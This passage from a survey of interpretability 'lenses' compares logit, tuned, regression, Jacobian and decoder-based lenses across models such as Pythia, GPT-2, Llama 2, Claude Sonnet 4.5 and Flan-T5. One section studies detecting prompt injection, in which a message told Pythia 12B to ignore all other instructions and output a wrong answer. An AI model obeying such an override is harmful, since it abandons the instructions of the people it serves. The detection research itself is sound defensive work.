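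Causal basis extraction finds the direction with the most influence on the lens, then the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each of these directions from the model's hidden states and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of the 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the lens also influenced the model.

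This is good evidence that the lens does not depend on information the later layers ignore, at least at that layer. But layer 18 is late, and the residual stream carries much of its content from there directly to the unembedding. A direction can also matter to the lens and the model for different reasons. The lens might translate a direction that means "in France" directly into "Paris", while later layers use it to look up the city.

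Belrose and colleagues therefore also tested whether the two outputs change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced their content with content from another text. They compared the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities with the change in the model's. The changes were more alike at later layers, so the causal evidence for the lens is weakest in the early layers, where a trained translator is most needed. At every layer, the changes were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

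### Detecting prompt injection

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log-probability the lens gave to each possible answer. They fitted outlier detectors to these layer-by-layer trajectories for normal prompts only, then tested whether the detectors flagged the injected prompts.

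The table gives results for one detector, the local outlier factor. Each number is the probability that a random injected prompt looks more anomalous than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives results for a simpler method, which measures how far the hidden state at a single middle layer is from those of normal prompts.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance at one layer |
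|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With the other detector, an isolation forest, the logit lens came closer to the tuned lens on several tasks (0.89 against 0.99 on BoolQ). The simple distance did at least as well as the tuned lens on every task except ARC-Challenge. Injection therefore changes the trajectory clearly enough to detect without a trained lens. Pettyjohn and colleagues reproduced the near-perfect scores on the first five tasks with their thin translators, averaging 0.997.

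Belrose and colleagues also used the saturation layer to estimate how difficult a question is. They compared it with the point in training after which Pythia 12B's answer to the question no longer changed. On all 11 tasks, answers the model learned late also tended to settle in later layers. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight tasks. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions are duplicates, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

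### A map fitted by regression

Working at the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix A for each layer by linear regression, minimizing

Σ |A h(ℓ) − h(L)|²

where h(L) is the final hidden state at the same position. They then passed A h(ℓ) through the model's output step. The method has no constant vector, and it needs far less computation than training on the KL divergence. It used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each.

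Regression is trained to reproduce every coordinate of the final state, including any that the unembedding ignores, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match only the probabilities computed from that state. Neither group compared its results with the other's.

In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the regression map's top token matched the model's final choice 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, its match rate was generally more than 20 percentage points higher than the direct reading's. The gain was even clearer in BERT, which fills in hidden words. In the first ten of BERT's 24 layers, the direct reading matched almost none of the final choices, while the regression map matched more than a quarter from layer 3 onward. Yom Din and colleagues also checked by hand which of the top five tokens fitted the sentence grammatically, and found that 85.4% did with the map and 52.8% without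 it. Much of the logit lens's failure in BERT's lower layers is therefore a format mismatch that a single matrix can correct.

The map also makes early exit more efficient. Yom Din and colleagues stopped the computation once the top token's probability was far enough above the second token's. With the threshold set so that 95% of predictions matched the full model's, the 24-layer GPT-2 skipped 3.3 layers on average with the map and 1.4 without it.

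### Does the map find a prediction or make one?

The main objection to trained lenses is that they may extract predictive information that the model itself does not use as a prediction. Suppose that, at some middle layer, the state after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" encodes only the fact that the tower is in France. If "Paris" usually follows in such contexts, a translator can learn to turn the direction for France into a high logit for "Paris". The lens then predicts "Paris" before the model has retrieved it. Training the lens to match the model's own output does not prevent this, because the lens can still compute that output differently from the model.

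Barez and colleagues warn that translators may hide intermediate steps in this way and make early readouts resemble the final output. According to *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), tuned lenses, like probes, measure the information available in a state but do not identify the computation behind the model's output.

Although the tuned lens is trained to imitate the model's final output, its predictions from early layers can be more accurate than that output. When Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing wrongly answered examples, the lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

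Quite different translator matrices can give nearly the same readout, since they only need to agree on the states that actually occur. A translator's matrix therefore doesn't necessarily describe how the model changes coordinates. When Pettyjohn and colleagues compressed a full translator for GPT-2 to their thin form, the final-layer KL divergence rose by 54%, but a translator trained in the thin form from the start came within 7% of the full one.

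Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that a readout can be a poor guide to where an intervention will work. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they ranked component types by how many toxic tokens the lens showed in each type's output, and again by how much toxicity fell when they modified that type. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. Feed-forward outputs showed the fewest toxic tokens, but modifying them reduced toxicity the most.

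### Frequent words in the first layers

The objection bears directly on Gupta and colleagues' finding that early layers mostly predict common words. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent in Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. They conclude that the model starts from word frequencies and refines its prediction as context becomes available.

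The lens could produce this pattern by itself, even if the hidden states contained no prediction. If a hidden state held no information about the context, the translator with the lowest KL divergence would ignore the state and always output the final layer's average distribution. The most frequent token would then rank first at every position.

Gupta and colleagues ran several checks for such an artifact. They showed that the lens's average probability for each token at each layer is close to the final layer's, so the lens does not inflate the probability of common words overall. But training on KL divergence pushes these averages together whether or not the state is informative. They also argue that an artifact of training would appear at every layer, whereas common words dominate only the early ones. However, a lens would fall back on frequency only where the state contains little information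 about the final prediction, so the artifact could also be limited to early layers.

A more informative check was to retrain the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, so the result is not just due to how often training rewards that word. It remains unclear whether later layers use this early guess.

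On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the permitted answers (A, B, C and D, or "positive" and "negative") reaching the top ranks by about the middle of the model, which chooses among them later. Gupta and colleagues tested this causally, without relying on the lens, by inserting a hidden state from a run on a sentiment question into a run on a question with options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer the lens had indicated. The exception was Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, stayed in the top ranks. These results support using the lens to estimate when a model settles on a type of answer, but they don't test the common words in the first layer.

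Gupta and colleagues also measured how deep in the network different predictions form. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. Part of this difference may come from the lens, because if it produces common words by default, determiners will often be right early without any computation. That explanation is harder to apply to names. For three-token facts such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Each token becomes easier to predict once the earlier ones are in the text.

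### "It was the best of times"

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) gives an example in which the tuned lens seems to reveal intermediate steps instead of skipping them. The model is a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter transformer built so that many of its internal values lie between 0 and 1 and act as detectors. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", it continues with "worst".

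Oskin decoded what each layer's attention and feed-forward network added to the residual stream. Words related to the answer appeared only in layers 9 to 11 (counting from 0) with the logit lens, but about six layers earlier with the tuned lens. "Worst" was among the top tokens for the feed-forward network in layer 3, and "opposite" ranked first in layer 5, where attention produced "ever", "imaginable" and "possible". Oskin interprets this as a search for an antonym within a superlative phrase, which the last layers turn into a specific word.

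This interpretation is plausible, since "opposite" describes a step toward the answer rather than the answer itself. But the comparison was biased toward the tuned lens, because Oskin read the logit lens only at the last position and the tuned lens at whichever position gave the most relevant words. In layer 3, "worst" came fifth, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration", and in layer 4 it was absent from the top five. Oskin ran no intervention to test whether the model used these steps. The phrase is also famous enough that the model may have memorized it. Belrose and colleagues suspected memorization when Pythia 12B became very confident at early layers after reading the opening of the same sentence.

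### What a state contains and what the unembedding expresses

The hidden state and the unembedding can be mismatched even at the last layer. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied final hidden states at different points in training. They call information "available" if a linear probe can extract it, and "natively expressed" if the model's own unembedding scores the correct answer higher than an incorrect one. These terms correspond to "recoverable" and "aligned".

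After 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the total, Pythia-1B wrongly preferred "is" to "are" as the next word in "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues multiplied the same hidden state by the fully trained model's unembedding matrix, "are" scored higher. On a set of such prompts, this swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. Accuracy fell to 56.6% when they first rotated the later matrix to match the earlier one as closely as possible, so the gain depended on the later matrix's coordinates.

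In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's own choice between the verb forms was at chance. Even the best unembedding from the other intermediate checkpoints did no better. The state may store grammatical number in a direction that does not affect the difference between the two verb forms' logits, like the third coordinate in the toy example.

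He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. The gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but not until step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. Each setting had one run, and final losses were nearly equal. The experiment suggests that part of the early gap arises because the unembedding lags behind the layers below it.

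A tuned lens would probably miss the information that the probe found at step 512. It is trained to match the model's output, which was at chance between the two verb forms, so training would not reward it for extracting grammatical number. A tuned lens can therefore leave out information that the model has not learned to express in its output. It can also complete a computation that the model has not finished.

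On several tasks the gap largely closes later in training, but it persists in some finished models. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a probe recovered a count almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) from states in which the logit lens found the right number at most 23.4% of the time. Those states were averages over several positions, so they don't occur at any single position. At the position where the model gives its answer, the logit lens reached 41.6%. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) reports that in three models for text, images and sound, probes detected a misleading signal with 83% to 99% accuracy, while the logit lens showed almost nothing at any layer. The paper notes that a tuned lens might show more.

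A trained lens does not always help. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. In the best case, a tuned lens raised the share of decoded tokens related to the correct output from 3.4% to 5.3%. The paper counts this as strong evidence that a change of coordinates alone does not explain the poor decoding. But its translators could only rescale each coordinate separately, so they could not have undone a rotation like the one in the toy example.

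*LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens on image positions in language models that also accept pictures. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four models and did worse in the other three. This is probably because such models usually aren't trained to predict the next token at image positions, so their final output there isn't a meaningful prediction for the lens to match.

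## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the words held in its middle layers

A tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it can hide whatever else a layer represents. Some predictions depend on a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. If a middle layer represents "spider" but the tuned lens already shows "8" at that layer, the lens misses "spider".

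In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words held in a model's middle layers. They developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a decoder-only model. Their experiments are the strongest evidence so far that the middle layers of such a model hold something other than a preliminary prediction of the next token.

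### From derivatives to words

The Jacobian lens lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the hidden state h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of a final state per unit change in coordinate j of the intermediate state.

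Gurnee and colleagues compute these derivatives for each position t and every position t′ that is the same or later. They average over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where L is the last layer. (On Sonnet 4.5 they stop one layer earlier, because the last layer sometimes adds noise.) The result is one matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own output step:

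p(ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

In the toy model, suppose raising the first coordinate of a middle-layer state by 0.01 shifts the final state by (0.01, 0) at the same position and by (0, 0.03) at the next. Per unit of change, these effects are (1, 0) and (0, 3), and their average, (0.5, 1.5), is the first column of J. For the state (1, 0), J h equals this column, so without normalization the Jacobian lens gives logits of 1 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "the". The logit lens gives 2, 0 and 1, ranking "Paris" first because the state promotes that word at the same position. The Jacobian lens ranks "Rome" first because it also includes the next position, where the state promotes "Rome" more strongly.

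Averaging over many texts matters because a derivative from a single prompt also reflects how the model uses the information in that prompt. In a question about capitals, strengthening "France" in the hidden state may make "Paris" more likely. Most texts that mention France aren't questions about its capital, so the effect on "France" itself should dominate the average.

The logit lens is a special case of the Jacobian lens. Later layers add to the residual stream, so the derivative at the same position is the identity matrix plus the derivative of what those layers add. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix. The tuned lens also uses one matrix per layer, but it learns which outputs usually accompany a state, whereas the Jacobian lens measures which outputs a small change to the state would promote.

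Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, illustrates the contrast in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) with a state that represents "basketball". A regression predicts the final layer's contents from that state, including everything that later layers usually derive from basketball. The derivative mostly captures the word's direct effect on the output, because a very small change to the state barely alters those later computations.

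The method is limited because it averages derivatives across texts. A derivative describes only small changes, and effects that differ in sign between texts cancel in the average. Each readout is also a list of single tokens, so the concept "prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites a finding that the lens favors directions in which a small change grows from layer to layer and has consistent effects across contexts. The lens could therefore miss information that later layers use without amplifying it.

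### "Count to five and introspect deeply"

Given this prompt, Sonnet 4.5 counts to five. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens ranks "halfway" and "done" highly. These words track the model's progress but appear in neither the prompt nor the output. "Thoughts", "AI" and "claude" also rank near the top, although the model writes nothing about itself. In the last few layers, the token the model is about to output replaces these words.

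Gurnee and colleagues chose which words to highlight, and a long ranked list will often contain a few that seem to fit. In a more controlled experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, then read the hidden states at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". The next token there is "edly", but across a range of layers the lens ranked "orange" first. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven". The last layers again showed "edly".

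A draft of the next token would have been the same in both cases. Over many trials, the target words almost never appeared without an instruction. Mentioning a topic could have nearly as strong an effect as asking the model to concentrate on it, so "orange" may have appeared because it is associated with words in the prompt. Association explains the arithmetic less well, because the prompt contained neither "nine" nor "seven".

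### Three ranges of depth

Gurnee and colleagues give depth as a percentage, from 0% at the first layer to 100% at the last. Up to about 38%, the readouts are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92%, they contain concepts related to the text or the task. Above 92%, they show what the model is about to output.

Two measurements support this division. The lens's top tokens almost never included the model's next token in the early layers, but did so slightly more often through the middle range and much more often in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how often the same word ranked first at nearby positions. This happened most often in the middle range and fell toward chance at both ends. Next-token predictions usually change from one position to the next, so words that persist are unlikely to be such predictions.

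Both measurements rely on the Jacobian lens, so the noise in the early layers could be a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test without it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, and varied the weights. In the early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually with the mixture. From a depth of about 38 onward, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model's representation does change at that depth, although early layers may still hold words in a form that the lens cannot read. The upper boundary of the middle range is less certain because Gurnee and colleagues set it after inspecting the data, without an independent definition of where the range ends.

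The words found by the lens make up a small part of what the middle layers contain. Typically about 25 of them are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

Finding "spider" in a readout shows that the word is *recoverable*. To test whether later layers *use* it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the hidden state. Each vocabulary token has a vector at each layer, its row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ). They estimate how much of the state lies along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the amounts are 3 and 0.5, for example, the new state is

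h − 2.5 v(spider) + 2.5 v(ant)

When they did this at every position in the prompt about the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5's top prediction changed from "8" to "6". They repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that require a similar unstated step, choosing the replacement word at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the new word became the top prediction in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a larger Claude model, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

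The vector for "spider" might contain a trace of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17 percent earlier. If those swaps had worked through a trace of the answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth as swapping the answers, so the result suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

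Swapping vectors is less reliable when the same pair is used for several questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, these swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved words whose vectors were only weakly present in the original state. Swaps between number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model does not represent small numbers along the vectors for their tokens.

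The lens can also show a word that the model does not use for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 two tasks involving passages in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" in both. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

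In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was likely to output. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less. They also use the lens in safety audits, where it can reveal considerations that a model does not mention in its output.

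### Three lenses on the same prompts

On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars" and finally "red". The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" below a depth of 58, then also showed "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from a depth of 38 onward. It had learned to infer the likely answer from early evidence, which pushed "Mars" to lower ranks.

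Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words. The Jacobian lens ranked these words highest in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and word associations, and larger on translation, order of operations, rhyming and spelling errors. The tuned lens came last. It found almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the researchers read the state at a position whose next token was only a period or a line break. The comparison suited the Jacobian lens, because every prompt involved an intermediate word that differed from the output.

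The lenses ranked differently at predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", because they designed the Jacobian lens for a different purpose. Swapping words along its vectors also redirected the model's answers more often than swapping them along the other lenses' vectors, so its advantage goes beyond producing plausible lists.

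Most of that advantage seems to come from including effects on later positions. Nanda points out that versions of the lens limited to one position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in the numerical comparison. In an independent test on Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found four cases that only the Jacobian lens detected and none that only the logit lens detected. If the two were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur one time in eight.

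In the same comparison, the tuned lens's matrix barely changed the hidden state in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Almost all of the difference from the logit lens came from the constant vector, so the tuned lens produced much the same prediction whatever the state contained. This artifact could explain the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia's first layers, although Pythia may differ from Sonnet 4.5 in this respect.

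### English words in Llama 2

Researchers had seen signs of such intermediate words before the Jacobian lens existed. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 to translate French words into Chinese. Given "fleur", the model correctly produced 花, but the logit lens showed the English word "flower" in the middle layers.

In the 80-layer version, the distribution was nearly uniform up to layer 40, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. From layer 41 to 70, entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits and the English word dominated. The Chinese word replaced it in the last ten layers. Wendler and colleagues found similar patterns when the model had to fill in a missing word, and when the output was in German, French or Russian. They avoided the tuned lens because it could have turned a state that resembles "flower" into a prediction of 花.

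Wendler and colleagues measured how much of each hidden state in Llama 2 lies in the directions that the unembedding reads. On a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%, the states scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end. They infer that the middle layers mostly represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because about 90% of the training text was English. So Llama 2 doesn't necessarily translate first into English and then into Chinese.

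To test the role of such English words, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). However, Nanda suspects that the vectors for "big" and 大 overlap, in which case the swap would also alter the Chinese word directly. English tokens may also have slightly longer unembedding vectors, which would bring them into the top ranks more often. The experiments are stronger evidence for a representation shared between languages than for a specifically English one.

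Later research found other intermediate forms. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in other scripts. When Llama-2-13B wrote the word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40, which spell the word's sound in Latin letters. Similar fragments appeared in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B for all five target scripts tested. Since these fragments represent sounds, proximity to an English concept cannot explain them. The paper also cites evidence that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese in their intermediate layers, depending on the target language.

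Late layers can determine which script a model writes in. Gurgurov and colleagues took the outputs of five attention heads in layers 20 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B from runs on Hindi in Devanagari and inserted them into runs on Hindi in Latin letters. When they did this throughout generation, the output switched to Devanagari every time. Five randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

### Middle layers as a contest between candidates

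Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) instead describe the middle layers as sorting possible next tokens. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, they trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the directions in the hidden state that the lens corrected most strongly, then measured how similar these directions were in neighboring layers. Similarity rose in the lower layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the top. They used the two turning points to divide the model into three phases.

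In the first phase, about 20% of the layers, the model's final prediction is already among several leading candidates. In the second, about 59% of the layers, one candidate gradually becomes the strongest. In the third, the last 21%, large updates convert this candidate into the format that the unembedding uses. The tuned lens ranks the final prediction first at about 56% of positions in the second phase, while the logit lens does so at only 3% to 10%. The logit lens reaches 30% to 50% in the third phase. The middle phase is longer in deeper models, while the other two stay about the same length, so Lombardo and colleagues conclude that additional layers mainly help to choose between candidates.

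| Model and lens | Lower layers | Middle layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jacobian lens | Up to 38%: noise | 38–92%: concepts | Above 92%: imminent output |
| Llama 2 70B, logit lens | Up to 50%: nearly uniform | 50–88%: English word | Above 88%: word in the target language |
| Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, tuned lens | Up to 20%: several candidates | 20–79%: one candidate pulls ahead | Above 79%: final token in output format |

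What each account can find depends partly on its lens. A tuned lens can show competing candidates for the next token but tends to miss "spider", while the Jacobian lens is poor at showing those candidates. A middle layer could contain both the candidates and words like "spider", since the words found by the Jacobian lens occupy so little of the hidden state. The removal experiment on Sonnet 4.5 fits this view, because removing those words preserved most predictions on ordinary text but not two-step answers.

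The geometric evidence also has weaknesses. Pettyjohn and colleagues' results suggest that different translator matrices can give nearly the same readout, so a matrix's strongest directions may reflect the lens more than the model. Lombardo and colleagues ran no interventions, and they acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases is correlational.

Even in the first layer, their lenses ranked the final token first at between a fifth and a third of positions. Always guessing the same token could not achieve this, because no single token is common enough. But a lens could achieve much of it by learning which tokens usually follow the current one, so the early candidates may come from these learned pairs rather than from a prediction the model has already formed.

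### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication found no benefit from the Jacobian lens on GPT-2. It compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on 60 held-out prompts, measuring where each ranked the model's own top next token. In the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands in the early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two. In the 355-million-parameter version, the logit lens did clearly better at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, with ranks of 220 and 221.

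Model size is one possible explanation. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have a comparable middle range. But the Jacobian lens did no better relative to the logit lens in the larger of the two GPT-2 models than in the smaller one. GPT-2 is also an unusually favorable case for the logit lens, because its middle layers are already well aligned with the unembedding and leave little to correct.

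The replication averaged over 30 passages, compared with 1,000 in the original, but the smaller sample probably matters less. With 150 passages, the Jacobian lens still trailed at all 11 layers. On Sonnet 4.5, ten passages were enough for it to beat both other lenses at finding intermediate words. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images, the pattern of similarity between layers was nearly the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000. Leaving out the first positions of each passage helped more, improving the typical early-layer rank on GPT-2 from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens remained far ahead.

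The strongest reply is that next-token prediction is the wrong test for the lens. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading the lens's output as a next-token prediction, because the output shows what the model could go on to say. The lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token on Sonnet 4.5, so the main GPT-2 result agrees with the original findings.

The replication also tested tokens one to five positions ahead, which is closer to the lens's purpose, and the logit lens did better there too. That result is harder to dismiss, although words such as "halfway" can be present in a hidden state without appearing in the text. Neither test involved finding or swapping known intermediate words, so the replication does not show whether GPT-2 holds any.

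Nanda and two collaborators ran such tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 passages. They reproduced the results for translation and spelling errors but not for rhyming and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in their setup or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step facts, exchanging the intermediate word had some effect, but exchanging the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. He still considers the core claims replicated. However, the evidence that an exchange in two-step facts acts on the intermediate word and not on the answer comes mainly from the Claude models.

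## Flan-T5, NLLB and Whisper encoders read through their decoders

The Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens all apply the model's own unembedding as their last step. An encoder's states reach the output only through cross-attention, so researchers need another way to turn them into text.

### Why an encoder layer has no next-token prediction

Training does not assign output tokens to particular encoder positions. The encoder also does not need to predict the next input token, because every position can attend to the entire input.

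Even the encoder's top layer does not determine a next token by itself. Let s be the decoder's hidden state at the position that will produce the next output token, and e(j) the encoder's final state at input position j. A cross-attention head computes

w(j) = softmax over j of (W_Q s · W_K e(j)) / √k

output = Σ w(j) W_V e(j)

where k is the number of entries in a key. The encoder's states stay the same throughout generation, while s changes with every token. If the answer is "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá", the same encoder states contribute to "The", to "capital" and to "Bogotá", and what they contribute each time depends on the decoder.

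### Substituting an earlier layer

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, use the entire decoder to read the encoder. For an input x and an encoder with n layers, the model normally computes

output = Dec(f(Enc(x, n)))

where Enc(x, n) stands for the states at all input positions after layer n, and f for the encoder's final normalization. DecoderLens replaces n with a lower layer i:

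output = Dec(f(Enc(x, i)))

The encoder runs only up to layer i. Every decoder layer computes its cross-attention keys and values from the normalized layer-i states, and the decoder generates text as usual. The method needs no training, and it returns a whole answer or sentence instead of a ranking of single tokens. It also works when the encoder and decoder have different widths and the unembedding therefore can't be applied directly to encoder states.

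The encoder's residual stream helps explain why the substitution can work. The encoder's top state is the layer-i state plus whatever the later layers add. Keys and values are linear functions of these states, so apart from normalization, those computed from layer i are part of the sum that makes up the keys and values the decoder normally receives. At lower layers, more of that sum is missing, and the states are less like those the decoder was trained on.

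*Diffusion Lens* (2024) makes the same substitution in image generators, which use a text encoder to process the prompt. The method generates an image from an intermediate layer of that encoder.

### The capital of Colombia

Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5, a version of Google's T5 trained to follow instructions, for the capitals of all 193 member states of the United Nations. They tested models with 0.78, 3.0 and 11.3 billion parameters, each with 24 encoder layers. The middle-sized model gave these answers for Colombia:

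| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

The right answer appears halfway up, gives way to an irrelevant sentence and the capital of Argentina, and returns at the top.

When prompts had normal capitalization, some intermediate layer in each of the three models gave more correct answers across the 193 countries than the top layer did. When the prompts were in lower case, the top layer was always best. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from tokenization. Flan-T5 splits 188 of the 193 country names into several tokens when they are in lower case, but only 87 when they are capitalized, so the encoder may need more layers to combine the tokens of a lower-case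 name.

They found the best intermediate layer by comparing all layers on the same questions, which gives the intermediate layers more chances than the single top layer to score well by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation because three models agree. They conclude that Flan-T5 encodes geographical information better in its intermediate layers, but the experiment does not show whether the encoder or the decoder stores the capitals. Layer 12 may represent only "capital" and "Colombia" in a form the decoder can use, and the decoder may then supply "Bogotá".

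### Logical formulas

The encoder's and decoder's contributions are easier to separate in a task with a simple output format and a known rate of success by chance. Langedijk and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to find truth values that make a logical formula true. For example, "a XOR not e" requires exactly one of "a" and "not e" to be true, so "a 1 e 1" is a correct output. The model has six encoder layers of width 128 and six decoder layers of width 64. After training on 800,000 random formulas with up to five variables, it solved 93% of new ones.

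Each of the five variables can be true, false or absent from the answer, so there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible non-empty answers. On average, 29% of them satisfy a given formula. Outputs from the embeddings and the first two encoder layers were correct less than 29% of the time, and many assigned values to variables that weren't in the formula, but nearly all had the correct format. When Langedijk and colleagues fed the decoder random noise, it still produced variables in the correct order, each with a truth value.

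At layers 3 and 4, the irrelevant variables largely disappeared and accuracy rose well above 29%. Layer 3 mostly gave what Langedijk and colleagues call local solutions, in which a variable is false if it appears with "not" and true otherwise, regardless of the rest of the formula. This solves "a and not b", but it fails on "not d XOR not a" because it makes both variables false and so both parts true. Layer 4 corrected this answer by making d true. In test formulas with two parts, layer 3 gave a local solution for at least one part in 87% of cases and for both in 53%. Layer 4 brought the largest improvement on formulas that need more than a local solution, but it still did worse on nested XORs.

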